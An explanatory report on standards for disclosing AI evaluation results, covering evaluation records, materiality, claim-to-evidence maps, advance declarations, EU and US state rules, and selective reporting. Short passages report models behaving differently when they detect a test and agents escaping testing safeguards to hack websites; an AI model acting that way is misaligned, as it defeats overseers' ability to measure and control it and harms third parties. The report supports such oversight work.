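# Standards for Disclosing AI Evaluation Results: Records, Evidence for Claims, Materiality and Advance Declarations

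## The problem a disclosure standard addresses and the parts it needs

A standard for disclosing AI evaluation results is a set of rules about what an organisation must publish when it reports how an AI system performed in a test. Leading developers publish such results regularly, and governments, customers, investors and researchers use them to judge what a model can do and how much risk it carries. The published result is often a single percentage, which is rarely enough to support these judgements. Two careful testers can put the same questions to the same model and get scores about fifteen points apart, and readers can't tell why from the scores alone.

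### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a stated scoring method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers can use on many models. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. The company Scale AI released it with the US government's AI testing centre in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly.

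The meanings of "evaluation" and "benchmark" vary. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

To run a benchmark, a tester needs a harness, the software that gives the tasks to a model and scores its answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that more than two dozen harnesses exist. The harness determines many small details, such as the wording around each question and what counts as an answer.

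The tester also has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training (fine-tuning) to get a model's best performance. Without elicitation, a tester may miss abilities that the model does not display under default settings, according to the International Network's guide. This matters most when a developer wants to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous, because a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough to elicit it.

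Developers publish the results in a model report, a document about a model and its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as other names for it.

### Who runs the tests and who relies on them

Much testing is first-party, meaning the developer tests its own model. Third-party testing is done by someone independent of the developer, such as a university group, a specialist company or a government body. The US testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

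However, readers can rarely compare a score with one reported by another party. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

Regulators use evaluation results to assess whether a model is dangerous. Buyers use them to choose products. In March 2026, for example, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, arranged with NIST to evaluate AI tools before federal agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Researchers use the results to compare models with one another and over time.

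Investors have recently joined them. When the developer Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned in its prospectus that models may be aware of being evaluated and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). An investor who takes these warnings seriously would want to know which published results they affect, and by how much. Few investors or purchasing officers can rerun a test, so they depend on what the tester chooses to record.

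### A historical case: one model, two scores

The best-known example is from 2023, when Meta's LLaMA 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters, had scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark. The benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, reports a score of 63.4. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, noticed that the ranking showed a much lower score.

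In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, the company behind the ranking, describes how it investigated by running the same questions through three pieces of software: the code written by MMLU's makers, Stanford University's HELM, and the harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Three of the eight models it tested show the pattern.

| Model | Original MMLU code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (early 2023) |
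|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The explanation lies in what each program accepted as an answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. The original code looked only at the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D, and took the likeliest of the four as the model's choice. HELM had the model produce its likeliest next token from its entire vocabulary, so a model that preferred some irrelevant word scored nothing on that question. The EleutherAI harness compared the four complete answers, letter and text together. For an answer *a* made up of tokens *a*₁, *a*₂, … *a*ₙ, it added up the logarithms of their probabilities:

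score(*a*) = Σₜ log p(*a*ₜ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

and counted the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. This is a different task. Under the first two methods the model picks a letter, while under the third the tester finds out which full answer the model considers the likeliest piece of text. Longer answers also tend to get lower totals, since every further token adds another negative number, unless the tester corrects for length.

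The prompts also differed slightly. The EleutherAI harness omitted the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face did not work out how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the scoring.

A reader cannot simply convert scores between the harnesses in the table, because none is consistently stricter than another. LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 6.6 points on HELM but loses to it by 3.9 points on the EleutherAI harness. Both models score lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM, while GPT-NeoX 20B rises from about the level of blind guessing (25% with four options) to a third of the questions right.

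None of the three programs was broken, and Hugging Face declined to say which was best. Volunteers later changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code. The problem was that people had published all these figures under the same label, "MMLU", without the details readers needed to see that they were not comparable.

The same kind of gap has appeared since. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured a Gemini model's MMLU score at 65.22%, when Google had reported 71.8%. It also says that many developers gave too little information about their prompts to recreate them. In Reuel and colleagues' 2026 data, scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure.

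### Four questions and four parts

In the LLaMA case, Hugging Face could find the cause by experiment because it had the model, the questions and the code. A reader of a report on a closed model and a private test cannot do this, and the report might be missing other facts besides the choice of harness. Such a reader needs answers to four questions, each of which corresponds to a part that a disclosure standard would need.

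| What the reader needs to know | Part of a standard | What the part is |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tester run? | Evaluation record in a canonical schema | A structured entry for one run and its result, in fields, names and formats that every tester shares |
| What did the developer leave out? | Materiality threshold | A rule for when a result, omission or change is important enough that the developer must disclose it |
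| What is the score supposed to show? | Claim-to-evidence map | A table or graph that links each published claim to the records and assumptions on which it rests |
| Did the developer choose the pass mark first? | Declaration | A dated test plan and decision rule, fixed before the results are known; the decision rule states which results would support the claim and which would defeat it |

A record that named the harness and its version would have quickly resolved the LLaMA puzzle. The shared format matters because there are so many records. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found 31 reporting formats among the public results they collected.

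Good records of published tests do not help readers learn about unpublished ones. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if a user got around them. They also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Omission is common in AI even where nobody suspects bad faith. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as fairness and privacy. No developer can publish every test it has run, and most readers would not want it to, so a standard needs a threshold for which results must be disclosed.

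Scores can also be hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues observe that some model reports state that a model performs above the human average but omit how expert the humans were. A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may lack the ability, the elicitation may have been weak, or the safeguards may have made the model refuse. A developer who writes "the model cannot do this" has chosen the first explanation, and under a claim-to-evidence map must show the evidence for it.

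A developer who sets the pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that supports their claim. The result is then poor evidence, because the claim could not have failed the test. Scientists in other fields address this through preregistration, which means fixing a study's plan before collecting the data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers preregistration best practice for AI evaluations too.

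No single standard appears to cover all four parts. They exist separately in reporting standards, data formats, preregistration protocols, laws, and rules that finance and medicine developed for their own purposes.

### Disclosure and quality

All four parts concern disclosure, which is separate from whether the test was any good. Suppose a developer measures hacking ability with multiple-choice questions about security vocabulary. It can publish every question, setting and answer, and fix the pass mark a month ahead, and still learn next to nothing about whether the model can break into a computer. The test lacks construct validity, which means it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. Tests can also go wrong because the model may have seen the questions during training, or may find a solution file that somebody left in the test environment.

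McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluations. This division is practical because testing methods are changing quickly. A standard that prescribed them would soon be out of date, whereas testers can record what they did whatever method they use. The drawback is that readers may trust a weak test too much because it is well documented.

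Disclosure helps with quality indirectly, because outsiders who can see the questions can object to them. It helps much less with faults that don't show in the record. One such fault is the problem Anthropic described to its investors, that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have noticed the test even if it never mentions it. Even a complete and honest record of such a run would mislead readers about how the model behaves outside tests.

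### Where the idea comes from

Medicine had reporting checklists well before AI did. CONSORT lists what a report of a randomised clinical trial should contain, and TRIPOD does the same for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), when the field had no standard way to document how a trained model performs. They proposed a record of one or two pages for each model, and compared it to TRIPOD and to the datasheets that come with electronic components. Their two worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. They were mainly concerned that such programs might fail more often for some groups of people than for others. They said their list of contents was neither complete nor fixed.

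Developers of far more general models then adopted the name and used the document to support claims about whether a model is dangerous, which its short, flexible format was not designed to do. Several separate efforts in 2025 and 2026 aim to address this problem, including the reporting standard STREAM, the shared data format Every Eval Ever and the reporting layer Evaluation Cards. Governments have also begun to write guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that members of the International Network agree that evaluators should explain their methods and describe each evaluation separately, but not on how flexible a report template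 should be.

### An invented example

An invented example illustrates the four parts. A developer wants to release a new model. The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards before release for any model that reaches a specified level of cyberattack capability. The developer wants to state publicly that the new model is below this level. To support the claim, it plans to give the model 200 cybersecurity tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. A harness will supply the tasks and check whether each attempt worked.

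The developer has not yet run any tests. It still has to choose which version of the model to test, whether to leave the safeguards on, what tools the model may use, and how many attempts it gets at each task. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. The developer also has to decide how many of the 200 tasks a model could solve and still count as below the level of concern. Each task is worth half a percentage point, so a few successes more or fewer could change the conclusion if the score fell near that limit.

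## What laws and codes already require developers to disclose

Four instruments set most of the legal minimum for disclosure as of December 2026. The European Union's Code of Practice spells out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) takes effect in two stages, in 2027 and 2028.

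The EU Code requires far more detail about each test than the American laws do, but most of that detail goes to a regulator. The American laws only require developers to publish summaries. All four deal with severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. None of them requires a developer to disclose its mathematics scores, for example, unless the scores bear on such a risk.

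### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

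New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives both dates).

The Act gives little detail about what an evaluation report should contain, so the Code matters more in practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.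 Meta still has to meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to write the report that the Code describes.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what belongs in that report, which they call the Model Report. On evaluations, a signatory must provide:

- all results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks;
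- how it ran and scored each evaluation, which tasks it used, and how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human scores (where these exist), between versions of the model and between test settings;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the regulator asks;
- what access and resources the testers had;
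- how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model.

The last item covers results for a model without its safeguards, the omission of which McCaslin and colleagues criticised. The random samples also matter, because a developer could otherwise choose flattering examples.

The signatory must also justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If no independent outsider took part in the evaluations, the signatory must explain why the Code's exceptions applied.

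The signatory sends the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market, and may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the evaluation results, so the AI Office could receive the results about three weeks after the justification.

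Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or predates the Code. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report.

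The Code has no penalties of its own. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information or access to a model, and can order a recall. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. It applies to "frontier" models, whose training (including later fine-tuning) took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The duties on test results apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

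The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in its ordinary model report. Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report too, but only with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

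The law sets no minimum length for a summary and doesn't list any facts about a test that the summary must contain. A developer could arguably comply with one paragraph saying that it tested the model for dangerous cyber abilities and found it below its threshold.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow definition. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A test of whether a model makes a human hacker more effective therefore arguably falls outside the definition. The EU Code, by contrast, expressly includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

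Another limit is that the transparency report is due only on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

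The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the transparency report, so it could presumably apply to a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wants to rely on this exemption would benefit from having a record of what it knew when it made the statement.

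Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and be banned from making misleading statements, but not face this penalty for making them.

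### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text, so summaries of the Act from 2025 are out of date. The new text is close to California's law and defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

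The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redaction almost word for word. But large developers must describe their frameworks "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

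New York also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement", but this covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not test results. The more important difference is that the new office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for more detail about evaluations without passing another law.

The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits take effect a year later. The act also follows California's text closely, with two additions that bear on evaluation results.

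Large developers must provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks, reports and statements. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor could confirm that a developer published the required summaries without determining whether its tests were good.

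Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. No other American AI law requires third-party audits, but the idea may spread. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license private organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme.

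All four instruments have separate rules for reporting incidents. A bad test result will not usually count as an incident, because the definitions in the state laws mostly require actual harm. Those definitions also include some cases where a model deceives its developer, but not when this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
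|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 (dates of the AI Act duties) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Who must report results | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What they report | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods and samples | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
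| Who receives it | AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public | The public | The public |
| When | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Models used only internally | No separate report | Confidential summaries to the state, by default every three months | As in California | As in California |
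| Permitted redactions | To the AI Office: only what national security law requires. In public: safeguards and commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | As in California | As in California |
| Independent check | External evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

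### Consumer law and the FTC's inquiry

Older laws that don't mention AI can also cover developers' safety statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

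The FTC confirmed that it was looking into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), as well as marketing materials. Over several months before the inquiry, OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped their testing safeguards and in some cases hacked government websites and Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models tried to access government sites (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

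Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The agency is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. This does not show that either company broke the law, since a subpoena only gathers information.

The request for both marketing materials and incident records would let investigators compare what a company told customers with what it knew. A claim-to-evidence map would let readers make roughly the same comparison, but here a government agency has to assemble the evidence itself after something has gone wrong. Consumer law has no threshold for computing power, so it can apply to companies that the state AI laws leave out. But it gives developers little guidance about what to record or publish before a release.

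### How far the rules supply the four parts

None of the four instruments prescribes a record format for evaluations. The legislative findings at the start of California's SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the provisions that follow contain no standard form. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries but doesn't specify any fields, so two developers could both comply with files that no program could compare.

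The EU Code lists what signatories must describe, including how they scored each test, but it doesn't require them to use the same terms or units. Another chapter of the Code includes a standard form, the Model Documentation Form, but it is for describing the model. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the additional documentation for systemic-risk models falls under the safety chapter, which has no equivalent form.

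The EU Code goes furthest in linking claims to evidence. The Model Report must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable, the results behind it, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail, which form a partial list of its assumptions. But the Code doesn't require signatories to show which result supports which step of the argument. A regulator with a long report would have to work that out, and the public summary may omit the results. The state laws ban misleading statements, which gives developers a reason to have evidence for their claims but doesn't require them to show it.

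The EU code's rules on pass marks require signatories to define measurable risk tiers in a framework, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation. Signatories must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Because that deadline is tied to the release date, a developer could still adjust the tiers after seeing its test scores, as long as it recorded the change in a dated log.

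The state laws work in a similar way. A large developer has to publish its approach to setting thresholds and can be fined for breaking its own framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither the Code nor the state laws require a developer to translate a threshold into a score on a particular test before running that test.

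The EU's test for a "similarly safe or safer" model comes closest to setting a fixed pass mark. One of its conditions is that the new model scores no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This condition is a decision rule, and the reference model's scores may exist before anyone tests the new model. However, the developer chooses the benchmarks and must also meet other conditions that involve more judgement.

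As for what may be left out, all four instruments rely on the word "material" without defining it.

Suppose the developer in the invented example is large enough to be covered by the state laws, has signed the EU Code and releases its model in early 2027. The AI Office would receive the score on the 200 cybersecurity tasks, an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and at least five random samples of the model's work. Readers in California, New York and Illinois would be entitled to a summary. In it, the developer could truthfully say that it assessed the model and found it below the level of concern, without mentioning that there were 200 tasks, how many attempts the model had at each, or how many it would have had to solve to change that conclusion.

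## Listing every evaluation and choosing which to publish

An accurate score can still mislead, because readers don't know which other scores the developer could have published. A developer can publish its model's highest scores to make it look capable, or the lowest to make it look safe. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe other ways to flatter a model, such as comparing it only with rivals it beats or picking the most favorable method of analysis. They point out that recent model reports from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. Developers usually choose a benchmark because it is popular.

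An evaluation inventory addresses this problem by listing every test that the developer ran on a model, including tests whose results stay private. Each test gets one line, so the inventory is much shorter than a full set of evaluation records. Readers can see that a published score was one of ten, even if the other nine scores are private.

### The lowest of ten runs

Picking among results biases a score even if every run is honest and identical. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a slightly different score each time it attempts the same tasks. Suppose that these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a developer runs the test *N* times and publishes only the lowest score, the expected value of that score is

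E[lowest of *N*] = μ − *c*(*N*) · σ

where *c*(*N*) is the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the effect for a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Number of runs | *c*(*N*) | Expected distance of the lowest score below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
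| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points |

On a test with 200 tasks, 3.1 points is about six tasks. Most of the bias comes from the first few runs, so a developer can benefit from it without a large budget. A developer that publishes its highest score instead biases the result upward by the same amount. Readers who know there were ten runs can adjust for the bias or ask for the average.

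The formula assumes that the model stays the same. If the developer tests different versions of a model, the scores spread out more, and some of the differences are real.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores *s*:

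P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400))

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers tested many private versions of a model at once and had a score published only for the version they chose to release. In a sample of contests between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

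They then tested how much a developer could gain. They submitted two copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. By the formula, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes in the ranking.

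Arena disputed much of this. It replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Arena's argument about the size of the benefit is stronger. It calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, allows every provider to test private versions.

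*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the study's simulation, distinguishes picking a lucky score from picking a better version. If a developer tries several versions and releases the one people like most, users get a better model, and its higher score is deserved. This largely answers the complaint for someone who only wants to know which released chatbot people prefer.

It doesn't help someone who wants to know how the other versions did. The software developer Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this, and argued that the hidden scores would show how good a company is at building useful models. The bias also fades only if new votes keep coming in. A developer's own safety test gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays in the model report until somebody repeats the test.

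Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions and shows those scores only to the developer. Arena now labels a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

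Developers that preview a model on Arena must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. Llama 4 showed the need for this rule. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it submitted was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). An inventory has to identify the exact checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that the developer tested, because one product name can cover several checkpoints.

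### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can also select results by choosing which safeguards to leave on during testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that readers need results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what a user could do after stealing the model or getting around its protections, while tests with them estimate what a user could do with the product as sold.

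A review of developers' reports, mostly on models from 2024, found that few gave results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested versions that rarely refused requests, but gave no results with safeguards. Meta publicly described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence that didn't make clear whether safeguards were on. OpenAI's report on its o1 model did compare results with and without safeguards.

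Bowen and colleagues showed why this matters by testing four models on chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. They lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice questions that the models almost never refused. They also had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

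| Model | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks like GPT-4o on ability alone and like the two weaker models on compliance alone. A developer would need both columns to see that o1 has dangerous knowledge behind fairly effective safeguards. The developer should then concentrate on preventing theft and stopping users from removing those safeguards. The compliance rates are rough because there were only 39 requests (10% is about four), and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

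In the invented example, the developer runs its model on the 200 cybersecurity tasks twice. The model solves 62 tasks (31%) with safeguards on, and 88 (44%) with safeguards off and full elicitation. If the developer publishes only the first result, readers will underestimate what the model can do by 26 tasks. The 13-point gap is unlikely to be random variation if repeat runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

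The developer wants to claim that the model lacks a certain level of ability, so the 44% result is far more direct evidence than the 31% result, which also reflects refusals. Publishing both is better still, although the two runs differ in elicitation as well as safeguards. To find out how much of the 13-point gap comes from each, the developer would need a third run with the safeguards off and the same elicitation as the 31% run.

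### What the inventory contains

The inventory should have a separate line for each combination of test, checkpoint, safeguard setting and elicitation method. Repeat runs need to appear too, either on their own lines or as a count. So do abandoned runs and tests by outsiders. Each line ends with one of four statuses:

- **Published:** the developer has made the result and its record public.
- **Summarised:** the developer has described the result without giving the full record.
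- **Withheld:** the test produced a usable result, which the developer is keeping private for a stated reason.
- **Invalid:** a fault in the test means that the result doesn't measure what it should.

Part of the inventory for the invented example might look like this.

| Test | Checkpoint | Safeguards and elicitation | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cybersecurity tasks | Release version | On; default settings | 62 solved | Published |
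| 200 cybersecurity tasks | Release version | Off; full elicitation | 88 solved | Published |
| 200 cybersecurity tasks | Release version | Off; full elicitation | Harness failed after 30 tasks | Invalid |
| 200 cybersecurity tasks | Earlier version | Off; default settings | Completed | Summarised |
| Outside company's hacking test | Release version | Off; company's own methods | Completed | Withheld: details could help attackers |

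"Invalid" is the easiest status to abuse, because most tests have some flaw, and a developer that looks for flaws only after an unwelcome score will find a reason to discard it. Applying the same checks to every run and keeping the discarded scores can reduce this risk. Stopping a run early creates a similar problem, because a software failure and a disappointing first half both leave an incomplete result. The entry for an abandoned run should therefore give the number of completed tasks and the reason for stopping.

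Large developers test their models constantly, so they also need a rule for what counts as one line in the inventory. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that the company repeats for each generation of models, AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring of real use, and warning signs that it tracks throughout training. A separate line for every automatic check at every step of training would make the inventory unreadable, so the developer could put such a series on one line, with the number of runs and the range of scores. Monitoring of real use isn't a planned test, so it can stay out of the inventory.

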